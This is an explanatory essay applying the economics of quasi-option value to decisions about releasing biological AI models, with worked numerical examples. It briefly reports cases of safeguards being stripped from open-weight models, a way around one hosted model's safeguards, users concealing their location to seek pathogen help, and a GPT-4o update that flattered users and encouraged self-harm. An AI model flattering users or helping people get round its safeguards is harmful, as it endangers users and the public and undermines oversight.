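# Irreversibility and the value of waiting in decisions about AI-enabled biological risk

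## The decision problem and its terms

Quasi-option value is the expected gain from being able to use later information, which a decision-maker forgoes by making an irreversible choice now. Economists developed the concept in the 1970s, in arguments over whether to build dams and roads on wild land. Some decisions about artificial intelligence and biology are also irreversible, and the people who make them can expect to know more about the consequences later.

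Suppose a laboratory has trained a capable biological model that predicts how changes to a virus would alter its behaviour. The laboratory could publish the model's weights, the parameters learned in training, which together with the code make up the working model. Anyone could then run and alter the model, so it would be said to have open weights. Or the laboratory could put the model under managed access for a year and then decide whether to publish the weights. Under managed access, people use a model through its developer, who can screen users, block requests or withdraw the model.

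Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, warn that once a developer has shared every component of a model, some version of it will probably always be available, and the developer will be unable to retrieve it. Users can also remove any guardrails. Publication is therefore irreversible. A laboratory that withholds the weights for a year can still choose afterwards whether to publish them, although it cannot undo the delay for anyone who needed them for research.

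Some developers choose arrangements in between. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structure, through a hosted interface, and lets academic and other noncommercial users download the weights. EvolutionaryScale offers its ESM3 model through an interface and has openly published a smaller version. The two-way choice is simpler and is enough to show the logic.

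### Uncertainty, irreversibility and learning

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the laboratory would calculate each option's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. It would then pick the option with the highest total. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, this procedure needs a correction only when all three of these conditions hold: the consequences are uncertain, one of the choices is irreversible, and there is a prospect of learning more.

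If the laboratory already knew how much good and how much harm the published weights would do in every future year, it would still have to look beyond the first year, because publication is permanent. *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) showed that it can be right to refrain from a development that yields a net benefit today if, before long, people would want to undo it and could not. But a planner who knows the future can finish that calculation today and gains nothing by postponing the decision, because no new information could change the answer.

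If the uncertainty is restored but the laboratory can recall the weights from every computer in the world at any time, it would publish if the coming year looked good on balance and recall the weights if later evidence was bad. *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics* (Dasgupta, 2017) shows, for the case of a forest, that when development is fully reversible the problem splits into two separate decisions. Today's choice depends only on today's net benefit, and the later choice depends on what is known by then. The laboratory would still have to weigh the chance of an epidemic during the first year against that year's benefits.

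The value of waiting depends on learning, which is easy to take for granted. If a year of managed access taught nobody anything about misuse, the laboratory would face the same odds in twelve months as now. As the OECD puts it, where ignorance cannot be resolved "there is nothing to be gained by delay". The information must also be able to change the decision. Even excellent research has no value for this decision if the laboratory would publish regardless of the findings. There may be other reasons to wait, such as building up vaccine stocks, but those are ordinary benefits of delay and belong in the ordinary weighing of benefits and harms.

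When all three are present, comparing permanent publication with permanent withholding leaves out the plan of withholding now, looking at the evidence and then choosing. Quasi-option value is the extra value of this plan over one that also withholds now but fixes next year's decision in advance. Dasgupta notes that this value exists even for a decision-maker with no aversion to risk.

Two related terms, real option value and the irreversibility effect, cause confusion. Real option value, a measure that the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for investment, is the extra value of being free to postpone an investment, compared with having to decide now or never. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) treats it and quasi-option value as separate concepts. The two can give different figures because freedom to postpone may be worth something even when nobody learns anything, for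 example if a project will pay better next year. The irreversibility effect is the result that expecting to learn favours the choice that can still be changed. This result holds only under certain conditions.

### The two kinds of AI system

General-purpose models are the systems behind chatbots. Developers can add planning, memory and the use of outside software to such a model to make an agent, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. Examples include AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and Evo 2. Evo 2 was trained on genomic data and can predict the effects of genetic variation.

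A general-purpose model could help cause an epidemic by making up for a user's missing expertise. It can explain, troubleshoot and suggest which tool to use. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, calls this lowering the barriers to entry. It requires no advance in biology, since the model only has to make existing methods accessible to more people. The standard measure of such help is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources alone.

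The worry about design tools is more about what an expert could make. Carter and Butchello describe tools that guide vaccine development by predicting how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads among people. Someone could use the same predictions to help design a more harmful variant. The Forum calls this raising the ceiling of harm. The division between the two kinds of system is rough, though, because agents can now select and operate design tools. A novice with an agent may be able to use software that once required years of training, and an evaluator who tests the agent and the tool separately may miss what they can do together.

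Both kinds of system also do a great deal of good, often through the same abilities that cause concern. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude, its general-purpose model, had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. The Forum cites a 2025 foundation model that generated a new hypothesis about the behaviour of cancer cells and pointed to a possible therapy. Some benefits are defensive. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for American investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures, among other things, and *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that such solutions deserve at least as much attention as the threat. If these papers are right, restricting AI could raise the risk from epidemics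 as well as lower it, and an analyst has to estimate both effects.

In late 2026 developers are handling the same problem in opposite ways. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic does not offer protein design and other research-biology capabilities for general use in its most capable model. The news site Forkast contrasts this caution with Evo 2, whose weights anyone can download. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a test of which biological requests AI models refuse, found the strongest guardrails in a handful of closed models, but these guardrails give little practical security if equally capable open models will answer. People do try to misuse the closed models. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) recounts five cases, recently disclosed by Anthropic, of users who hid their countries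 while asking for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Steph Guerra, who led a study of safeguards at the research institute RAND, told Owens in August that capabilities were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". That is one expert's judgement and may soon be out of date, but if it is correct, there is still something left to decide.

### The losses on each side

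The worst loss is a pandemic. Deaths are an irreversible outcome, meaning one that nobody can undo, and so is a pathogen that has become established in people. A reversible act can lead to an irreversible outcome. A laboratory can withdraw a model from managed access in an afternoon, but that does not undo an epidemic that an approved user has already started. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but it will not lead to such an outcome if no one ever misuses them.

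Holding back also causes losses, and some of them are just as irreversible. Capabilities that nobody releases do no good. Owens reports the concern that restricting what is publicly accessible will slow science, and a drug delayed by a year comes too late for the patients who died in that year. Complying with a rule costs money, and any of it that a later repeal would not recover is a sunk cost. A rule can also become entrenched, meaning that it stays in force after the reason for it has gone. A laboratory or a legislature may describe a restriction as temporary but never lift it, which makes the decision to wait permanent in practice.

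This is why people can use the same reasoning for opposite ends. Some want developers to withhold models while they learn more and release them later if they prove safe, while others want governments to put off regulating AI until they learn whether it is dangerous. The OECD discusses a similar argument for postponing climate controls because the science is improving. It responds that warming and the damage from it may grow while governments wait, so they have to weigh the irreversibility of the warming as well as the unrecoverable costs of action. For biological risk, a sunk benefit is the avoidance of irreversible harm that a policy would prevent if adopted now but not if adopted later. Anyone who proposes to delay regulation has to weigh the loss of that benefit against the value of what they expect to learn, and anyone who proposes to delay a model's release has to do the same for the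 research it would hold up.

### Wild land and the origin of the idea

The economists who first worked on this problem were thinking about canyons and forests. Fisher and colleagues complained in 1972 that the vast literature on the costs and benefits of water projects, going back to the 1930s, contained almost nothing on the value of the places those projects destroyed, apart from passing mentions of it as an "extra-economic" matter. They studied Hells Canyon on the Snake River, the deepest gorge in North America, which could stay wild or become a site for further hydroelectric development. They observed that much of the conflict would vanish if the change were reversible. Krutilla had already pleaded in 1967 for public protection of such places, and Dasgupta names that plea as the immediate inspiration for *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher,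 1974), which added uncertainty and the prospect of learning. In the same year, *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examined a planned ring motorway around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

### Irreversible and very large

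Although every decision is irreversible in the sense that nobody can return to the moment before it, Fisher and Krutilla (1983) argue in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* that the useful distinction is whether people can repair the consequences. A manufacturer who has produced too much can make less next time, but one who has built too large a factory has a lasting loss. Even that loss is very small for the economy as a whole.

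Their best example is Yellowstone National Park, where the geysers could be a source of geothermal power. Congress has protected them, but it could repeal the protection if the country needed the energy badly enough. If Congress had chosen power stations instead, extracting the hot water would eventually have stopped the eruptions, and there is no technical means of bringing Old Faithful back. The sums at stake could be large either way, but only the decision to build the power stations would be irreversible.

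For AI models, too, the irreversibility of a decision is separate from the size of the loss it might cause. Publishing the weights of a weak model is irreversible but matters very little, whereas suspending a popular model for a month could harm its users considerably and still leave every later choice open. Ordinary expected value already accounts for the size of a loss, while irreversibility affects the analysis through the choices that remain afterwards. An analyst who marks a decision as irreversible merely because it is frightening will therefore count the size of the loss twice.

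Irreversibility is a matter of degree. The OECD points out that a cleared forest may grow back as a different forest, and Fisher and Krutilla accept the economist Burton Weisbrod's argument that a very slow or very expensive restoration can justify the same care as an impossible one. The main questions about a decision on a model, a rule or a research programme are therefore how much it would cost to reverse and how long that would take.

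The analysis takes these matters in the following order:

1. Set out the choices, the possible outcomes and the evidence that might arrive, and calculate the value of waiting.
2. Identify which choice nobody can undo, keeping acts apart from outcomes.
3. Judge what people lose when capabilities and research come later.
4. Judge whether a government or a developer could really lift a restriction once it is in place.
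5. Estimate what people would learn by waiting, and how soon.
6. Check whether the prospect of learning favours caution in the case at hand, since the irreversibility effect has conditions.
7. Set the pace of release and the triggers. A trigger is an observable event, agreed in advance, that sets off an agreed change of policy.

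## How to calculate the value of waiting

The following example uses hypothetical numbers to show where quasi-option value comes from and when it changes the laboratory's choice between publishing the weights now and keeping the model under managed access for a year.

### A worked example

Payoffs here are gains or losses relative to managed access, so holding the weights back is worth zero. Publishing them brings a benefit of 10 in the first year and a total of 40 in later years. The model has a 0.05 probability of being dangerous, in which case publishing also causes an expected harm of 500 after the first year. The example leaves out discounting and assumes that the later benefits and harms are the same whether the laboratory publishes now or in a year, that the laboratory will publish if the evidence is reassuring, and that nobody else releases an equivalent model in the meantime.

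If the laboratory publishes now, the expected value is 10 + 40 − 0.05 × 500, which is 25.

Suppose instead that it holds the weights for a year in which nobody learns anything. At the end of the year it still expects a benefit of 40 and a harm of 25, so it publishes, for an expected gain of 15. It would have done better to publish at once, because waiting lost the first year's benefit of 10.

The comparison changes if a year of tests reveals whether the model is dangerous. With probability 0.95 the model is safe, and the laboratory publishes it and gains 40. With probability 0.05 it is dangerous, and the laboratory keeps the weights, gaining nothing but avoiding a net loss of 460. Holding is now worth 0.95 × 40 = 38, which is more than the 25 from publishing immediately, so the laboratory should wait. Quasi-option value is the amount that learning adds to the value of holding. Here it is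 38 − 15 = 23, since holding without learning is worth 15.

A shorter calculation gives the same figure. A laboratory that had published a dangerous model would want to take it back, and doing so would save 460. The chance of being in that position is 0.05, so the expected saving is 0.05 × 460 = 23. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, Graham-Tomasi (1985) interprets this quantity for land as the expected loss in cases where the decision-maker would reverse the development if that were possible. By waiting, the laboratory loses 10 but saves 23 on average, for a net gain of 13.

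### The two-period model

Arrow and Fisher, and Henry independently, modeled a planner who can develop a piece of land now, later or never. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the problem in a simpler notation that Hanemann had devised. Development is permanent. The planner knows the benefits of development in the first period but not in the second. Benefits are proportional to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop everything or nothing. The planner will learn the same information regardless of the first-period choice.

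For the laboratory, let R1 and H1 be the first-year payoffs from releasing and from holding, and let R2 and H2 be the payoffs in later years from having the model public and from having it withheld. The later payoffs are uncertain, and E stands for the average over all the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. The three values are then:

- Release now: R1 + E(R2)
- Hold and learn nothing: H1 + max(E(R2), E(H2))
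- Hold and learn the truth: H1 + E(max(R2, H2))

The second and third lines differ only in the order of the two operations. A laboratory that learns nothing has to average the later payoffs first and then pick the option with the better average. One that learns the truth picks the better option in each case, and the average comes afterwards. So:

Quasi-option value = E(max(R2, H2)) − max(E(R2), E(H2))

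In the example, this is again 38 − 15. The line for immediate release has no term for learning, because once the weights are public, the laboratory has no decision left that new information could improve.

Quasi-option value can never be negative. In every possible case, the better of the two payoffs is at least as large as the payoff from release and the payoff from holding, so its average is at least as large as the larger of their averages. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. A convex function curves upwards or is straight, and taking a maximum is convex. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, give the intuition that an informed decision cannot be worse than an uninformed one.

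The proof does not depend on risk aversion. If the laboratory's managers are risk-averse, they can measure the payoffs in utility instead of money, and the same proof applies.

If the laboratory would publish next year without further news, as it would here, the expected later payoff is the same whether it publishes now or holds, so it cancels out of the algebra. The laboratory then only needs to compare the first-year benefit of publishing, 10, with the quasi-option value of holding, 23. If the model looks so risky that the laboratory would not publish next year without reassuring news, holding also avoids an expected loss, which must be added to the value of holding.

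The calculated value of waiting depends heavily on the assumption that the first choice does not affect what is learned. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, point out that botanists can research the medicinal uses of wild plants without clearing the forest, whereas somebody has to drill a well to find out whether there is oil off California. When only development can produce the information, the case for some development is stronger. A laboratory's own tests fit the original assumption, since it can run them without publishing anything. Evidence about what the public would do with the weights may fit it less well.

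Arrow and Fisher, as quoted by Graham-Tomasi, first described quasi-option value as a reduction in the net benefits of development, not as a difference between two values of holding. Henry's definition was similar. Later writers treated it as a tax on development, or an equivalent subsidy to preservation, that would lead a planner who ignores learning to the right decision. Fisher and Krutilla derive the size of the subsidy and find that it equals quasi-option value. A laboratory that ignores learning compares 25 for release with 15 for holding. A subsidy of 23 raises holding to 38, and a tax of 23 lowers release to 2. Either way, holding is ahead by 13, which is the correct margin.

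Fisher and Hanemann also applied the method to a partly hypothetical case, a wild perennial relative of corn found in the mountains of the Mexican state of Jalisco. If its habitat survived, breeders might one day produce a corn that farmers did not have to replant each year. They assumed a 25 per cent chance that preservation would bring any benefit, and a 90 per cent chance that development would. The expected future benefits were $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development. Even though development had much higher expected benefits, quasi-option value was $0.328 billion, and the planner should develop the land only if the first-period benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by at least that much.

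### How the probability of danger changes the result

The 5 per cent figure is a guess in the example and would be a guess in practice, so this table shows how the result changes when that figure varies and the other numbers stay the same.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release now | Hold, learn nothing | Hold, learn the truth | Quasi-option value | Better choice with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
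| 2% | 40 | 30 | 39.2 | 9.2 | Release |
| 5% | 25 | 15 | 38 | 23 | Hold |
| 8% | 10 | 0 | 36.8 | 36.8 | Hold |
| 20% | −50 | 0 | 32 | 32 | Hold |
| 50% | −200 | 0 | 20 | 20 | Hold |

At 2 per cent, the laboratory should publish even though quasi-option value is positive, because the tests would save 9.2 on average, less than the 10 lost through delay. The break-even point is about 2.2 per cent, below which even perfect tests would not justify waiting a year.

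A positive quasi-option value therefore doesn't prove that waiting is right, though economists have confused the two. A. Myrick Freeman disputed that quasi-option value is always positive, but Fisher and Hanemann (1985) found that he had calculated the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. Arrow and Fisher had made clear that an irreversible action may still be the right one. Irreversibility reduces its benefits, which the planner then weighs against the costs as usual.

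In this example, quasi-option value rises with the probability that the model is dangerous until that probability reaches 8 per cent, then falls. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), a conference paper that translates the problem into the language of financial options, explains why. Quasi-option value is always the smaller of two amounts, which here are the expected loss from publishing a model that turns out to be dangerous and the expected benefit of publishing one that turns out to be safe. Below 8 per cent, the laboratory would publish next year if it had no test results, so the tests protect it from publishing a dangerous model by mistake. Above 8 per cent, it would go on withholding, so the tests protect it from withholding a safe model by mistake. At 50 per cent, the value of 20 comes entirely from the chance of learning that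 the model is safe, so a large quasi-option value should not be read as a measure of how dangerous a model is.

Biological risks are often less likely than the one in this example and far worse. An expected harm of 25 could also come from a probability of 1 in 2,000 and a harm of 50,000. Quasi-option value would then be just under 25, hardly more than before. For a laboratory that would otherwise publish, quasi-option value cannot exceed the expected harm, whatever combination of probability and severity produces it. However, the tests would have to detect a much rarer danger.

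### Tests that miss things

Real tests can fail to find a danger that is there. Suppose the tests catch a dangerous model with probability *s* and never raise a false alarm. If they catch it, the laboratory withholds the weights. If they find nothing, it publishes, and with a probability of 0.05 × (1 − *s*) it publishes a dangerous model. The value of holding becomes:

0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × (1 − *s*) × 460 = 15 + 23*s*

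Quasi-option value is now 23*s*, so it falls in proportion to the sensitivity of the tests, from 23 when they catch every dangerous model to zero when they catch none. Waiting is better than publishing now if 15 + 23*s* is more than 25, which requires *s* to exceed 10/23, or about 0.43. The delay would therefore be justified if the tests catch half of all dangerous models, but not if they catch only a third.

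The threshold is the value lost by waiting a year divided by the value that perfect tests would save. If the first year of publication were worth 20 instead of 10, the tests would have to catch 87 per cent of dangerous models. If it were worth more than 23, even perfect tests would not justify waiting.

False alarms raise the threshold further. If the tests wrongly flag one safe model in ten, the laboratory forgoes a benefit of 40 in those cases, which lowers the expected value of waiting by 0.95 × 0.1 × 40, or 3.8. The tests then have to catch more than 60 per cent of dangerous models before waiting is the better choice. An argument for delay therefore needs estimates of the tests' sensitivity and false-alarm rate, as well as of how bad the danger is.

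### Comparison with real option value

The laboratory's position is worth 38 if it can wait. If it had to choose today between publishing and withholding permanently, it would publish, which is worth 25. The difference, 13, is the real option value as Dixit and Pindyck measure it.

The real option value is 10 lower than the quasi-option value of 23 because it subtracts the first-year benefit that the laboratory forgoes by waiting. The quasi-option value assumes that the laboratory waits for the year and measures only how much learning adds to the value of waiting.

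In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) argued that the two measures are equivalent. He wanted environmental economists to be able to use the much larger literature on investment, including the theory of financial options. To prove the equivalence, he wrote the value of the decision as the larger of the values of acting now and waiting, once with learning and once without. He then subtracted one expression from the other and cancelled the common terms, which left the formula for quasi-option value.

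The cancellation in Fisher's formula is valid only if holding back is the better choice both with and without learning. The laboratory would publish at once if it expected to learn nothing, so the condition fails here. Publishing at once is worth 25, and holding back is worth 38 with learning and 15 without. The better choice is therefore worth 38 with learning and 25 without, a difference of 13. Fisher's formula gives 23 because it subtracts 15 instead of 25.

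Mensink and Requate (2005) rebutted the proof in *The Dixit–Pindyck and the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry option values are not equivalent*. They point out flaws in it and split real option value into quasi-option value and what they describe as the value of postponement irrespective of uncertainty. In the example, postponement without learning lowers the laboratory's payoff from 25 to 15, so the value of postponement is −10. Adding this to the quasi-option value of 23 gives a real option value of 13. According to the 2015 conference paper, Fisher conceded that the measures are equal only in special cases.

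Those cases exist, and Aslaksen and Synnestvedt fault Mensink and Requate for overlooking them. For example, if the chance of danger is 20 per cent, the laboratory would hold back with or without learning, and both measures come to 32.

Dixit and Pindyck's example shows the same gap as the laboratory example. A firm can spend 1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 now, and next year the price will move to either 100 or 300, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent. In the conference paper's calculation, building now is worth 600, committing to build next year whatever happens is worth 545, and waiting to see the price is worth 773. Real option value is 773 − 600, or 173. Quasi-option value is 773 − 545, or 227 when calculated from the unrounded values.

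Each measure needs its own decision rule, and mixing them up can reverse the answer. Traeger shows that a positive real option value is enough to justify postponement. If it is zero, the decision-maker should act now if the project has a positive expected value, and otherwise never. With quasi-option value, the decision-maker should first add what Traeger calls the simple option value, then compare the sum with the expected value of acting now. For the laboratory, the simple option value comes from keeping the chance to publish next year, which is worth 15 even if it learns nothing. Adding the quasi-option value of 23 gives 38, which is more than the 25 it expects from publishing now, so it should wait. Comparing 25 with 23 alone would wrongly favour publishing.

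The conference paper concludes that quasi-option value has only limited use in applied work. That may be fair for a single yes-or-no decision, since real option value gives the net gain from waiting directly. But quasi-option value isolates the part of that gain that comes from learning. People often disagree about that part when they discuss AI and biology, and an analyst can scale it up or down as the expected quality of the tests changes.

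### What the information is worth

*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) examines how quasi-option value relates to the value of information, a standard idea in decision theory. The value of information is the most that a decision-maker should pay to learn something before choosing. Quasi-option value is the value of information to someone who has already decided to hold back for now.

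How much a laboratory should spend on testing depends on whether it has already committed to waiting. With tests, its best plan is worth 38. Without them, its best plan is to publish now, which is worth 25. The tests are therefore worth 13 to a laboratory that is still free to choose, and 23 to one that has committed to waiting. If they cost 15, the committed laboratory should buy them, but the one still free to choose should publish now, because waiting and testing would leave it with 38 − 15 = 23, which is less than the 25 from publishing. A manager who budgets for tests by quasi-option value alone can end up paying for a delay that leaves the laboratory worse off than publishing now.

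Fisher and Hanemann prove that quasi-option value is an upper bound on the unconditional value of information. The conference paper disputes this and says that Hanemann made a mistake. The disagreement comes from different baselines. If publishing in the first year brought a loss of 10 instead of a gain, perhaps because the laboratory had not finished its documentation, publishing now would be worth 5, and a laboratory that had to decide now or never would publish. Real option value would be 38 − 5, or 33, which is more than the quasi-option value of 23. But Hanemann's baseline is an uninformed laboratory that may still postpone. It would wait a year and expect 15, so the information is worth 38 − 15, or 23, and the bound holds.

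Quasi-option value can be read as a value of information, so another way to estimate it is to ask the decision-maker directly. Fisher and Hanemann propose asking how much they would pay for information that arrives before the next decision, assuming that they do not give up the choice in the meantime. They admit that the question is complicated and suitable only for a sophisticated respondent. The directors of a laboratory or a regulator might qualify, and their answers would at least show whether they expected to learn anything from a delay.

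### When the choice is a matter of degree

A laboratory may be able to publish part of what it has, such as a smaller model or some members of a family of models. If every payoff is proportional to the share published, this option adds no value, because the best choice for one part is also the best choice for the whole. Often, though, the first part published will bring most of the early benefit.

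Suppose that the first-year benefit is 10 times the square root of the share of the material published, while the later benefits and the harm remain proportional to that share. Publishing a quarter of the material would then bring half of the first-year benefit. A laboratory that expects to learn nothing should still publish everything, but one that expects to learn the truth in a year should publish about 5 per cent now and hold the rest. This plan is worth 39.1, slightly more than the 38 from holding everything. Each further percentage point published now would add 0.23 in expected losses that the tests could have prevented, and beyond about 5 per cent the extra first-year benefit is smaller than that.

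Graham-Tomasi proposes calling this charge on each unit the "quasi-option tax" and keeping "quasi-option value" for the total gain from learning. In the all-or-nothing problem both are 23, because there is only one unit to release. If the laboratory publishes 5 per cent, the tax is still 23 per unit, but the total gain from learning is about 22, because the tests can protect only the 95 per cent not yet published.

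The value of learning is also a less secure reason to release less now when any amount can be released. Hanemann found that some of the conclusions need modification when choices are continuous in this way. Fisher and Krutilla report his earlier result that the prospect of learning does not always reduce development when the planner can develop any fraction of the land. They recover the usual result by dividing the land into separate areas, where each area's benefits are proportional to the amount developed there and don't depend on what happens in the others. In the survey *Quasi-Option Value* (1993), Graham-Tomasi warns that without some such restriction the tax could be negative, in which case the prospect of learning would be a reason to release more.

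A laboratory could treat each model in a family as a separate area of this kind. But Fisher and Krutilla considered the assumption of independence less plausible than their others, and it is doubtful for software that users can combine. If two tools are much more dangerous together, the harm from publishing one depends on whether the other is already public.

### Two common errors

The first error is to count quasi-option value twice. Analysts often set out a problem as a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur. If the tree includes the plan of holding the model, testing it and publishing it only if it is safe, it already gives the full value of 38. Adding 23 for "the value of keeping options open" would give 61, which is more than any plan open to the laboratory is worth. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) agree with Freeman that quasi-option value is a result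 of a properly structured analysis, not an input to it. Adding it corrects a simpler calculation in which the analyst has replaced the uncertain payoffs with their averages, as when 23 is added to 15 to give 38.

Double counting doesn't change the decision in the base example, where holding is already the right choice. But if the chance of danger is 2 per cent, holding is worth 39.2 and publishing now is worth 40, so the laboratory should publish. An analyst who added the quasi-option value of 9.2 a second time would value holding at 48.4 and wrongly recommend it.

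The other error is to claim quasi-option value where nobody will learn anything that could change the decision. Suppose the laboratory knows that a year of research will move the estimated chance of danger from 5 per cent to either 3 or 7 per cent, with equal probability. It would publish in either case, because both are below 8 per cent, so the research has no value for this decision. Graham-Tomasi (1993) gives the general condition that some of the possible messages must be good news and some bad. To meet this condition, a government that postpones a rule until the science is clearer has to name one finding that would lead it to adopt the rule and another that would lead it to drop the idea.

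## Identifying which choice cannot be undone

In the laboratory example, the choice was between publishing the weights and holding them, and only publishing them was permanent. In real disputes, people use "irreversible" for a software release, a death, a statute and a lost year of research. An analyst who does not distinguish between these can attribute the value of later information to the wrong choice.

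### Acts that nobody can take back

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest irreversible act, since nobody can recall every copy, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts a model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. The developer loses all of these powers over downloaded copies.

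*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. That August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which soon had more than 3 million downloads a month from one website. OpenAI could not have recalled the downloaded copies. Other people can also change a model once its weights are published, and they have further trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

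Genome sequences and laboratory methods are just as permanent once someone has published them. Readers keep their copies of a paper even if the journal retracts it. In 2005 scientists completed and published the genome of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and it will remain available even if people come to regret publishing it. The danger from a published sequence can also grow for years, because what readers can do with it depends on the tools they have. The danger from released model weights can grow too, because users can later build them into more capable agents. A developer that tests a model only with this year's tools will therefore underestimate the risk it is committing to by releasing the weights.

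How much a release forecloses depends on what is already public, so the first release at a new level of capability forecloses the most. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested models on biological troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people rarely write down), gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. Other open models, including DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well as gpt-oss-120b. Withholding gpt-oss-120b would therefore have preserved little, since anyone could already download a rough equivalent.

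The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also mentions gated access and researcher-only access, which fall between hosting and open publication. If a developer sends the weights to selected laboratories, it knows who received them but depends on every recipient to keep them private. With 50 recipients, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 64 per cent.

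### Withdrawing a hosted model

A hosted model can be withdrawn quickly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that a directive received on 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. As far as Anthropic could tell, the directive had nothing to do with biology and was prompted by a way around Fable's safeguards that someone had used to find software flaws.

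The withdrawal was also reversible. The Commerce Department lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Users lost less than three weeks of access, although that time could not be recovered.

Withdrawal, however, protects people only from what users have not yet done, and only after someone has noticed a problem. Anthropic banned the accounts in the five biology cases it disclosed in September, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, but a banned user keeps every answer already received. Anthropic's (2026) report disclosing the cases also covers distillation, in which someone trains another model on a hosted model's answers. A successful distiller gets a model that has some of the hosted model's abilities and that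 the host cannot switch off, while a thief who copied the weights would get all of those abilities.

### A single commitment and a running risk

Publishing a model's weights and hosting the model need to be weighed differently. A developer that publishes the weights accepts the risk from all future use in one decision, while one that hosts the model accepts the risk for as long as it provides access and can decide again later.

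Suppose that a published model would have a 0.2 per cent chance each year of causing an epidemic, and would go on being dangerous for 20 years, until better defences made it harmless. Under managed access the yearly chance would be 0.05 per cent. The epidemic would cost 10,000 in the same units as the benefits. If the yearly chance is *h*, the chance of at least one epidemic in *T* years is:

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

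For the published model this is 1 − 0.998^20, or 3.9 per cent, so the expected loss is about 390. The laboratory has to weigh that loss against all the benefits of publication before it publishes. A year of managed access has an expected loss of 0.0005 × 10,000, or 5. The laboratory can compare that with one year's benefits and repeat the comparison next year.

Suppose research during the first year shows that both risks are ten times higher than anyone thought. A host can shut the model down, having run a 0.5 per cent risk, but a laboratory that published can do nothing about the 32 per cent chance of an epidemic over the remaining 19 years.

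The host has this advantage only if it reconsiders. If it leaves the model running for 20 years without a review, the original estimates imply a total risk of about 1 per cent. That is a quarter of the risk from publishing, but the host will have accepted it without making a decision.

The risk of an epidemic before the laboratory withdraws access belongs in the first-year payoff from holding, and quasi-option value does not cancel it. The earlier laboratory example set the payoff from managed access at zero, which is fine for comparing it with publication but hides this risk. The risk matters when the laboratory could also keep the model entirely private. If a year of managed access brings benefits of 3 and an expected loss of 5, the laboratory should instead spend the year testing the model with no outside users.

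### How reversible past outbreaks were

The deaths an outbreak causes are irreversible. Outbreaks differ in whether people can then get rid of the pathogen, how long that takes and what it costs.

SARS is the most encouraging case. The disease appeared in southern China in November 2002 and spread to more than two dozen countries. On 5 July 2003 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced that health authorities had broken the last known chain of transmission. It counted 8,096 cases and 774 deaths. With no vaccine or proven drug, the authorities found patients, isolated them and quarantined their contacts. This worked largely because people with SARS were most infectious when already visibly ill. The success was not quite final, because within a year the virus had infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. The Beijing infections spread outside the laboratory and killed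 one person.

People can also eradicate a disease that has been established for centuries, as they did with smallpox. It killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. A vaccine had existed since 1796, but in 1967, when the WHO intensified its eradication campaign, there were still over 10 million cases a year. Vaccinators then tracked outbreaks from village to village for a decade, at a cost of about $300 million. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. The campaign had unusual advantages: the virus had no animal host, its rash was easy to recognise, and one vaccination gave long protection.

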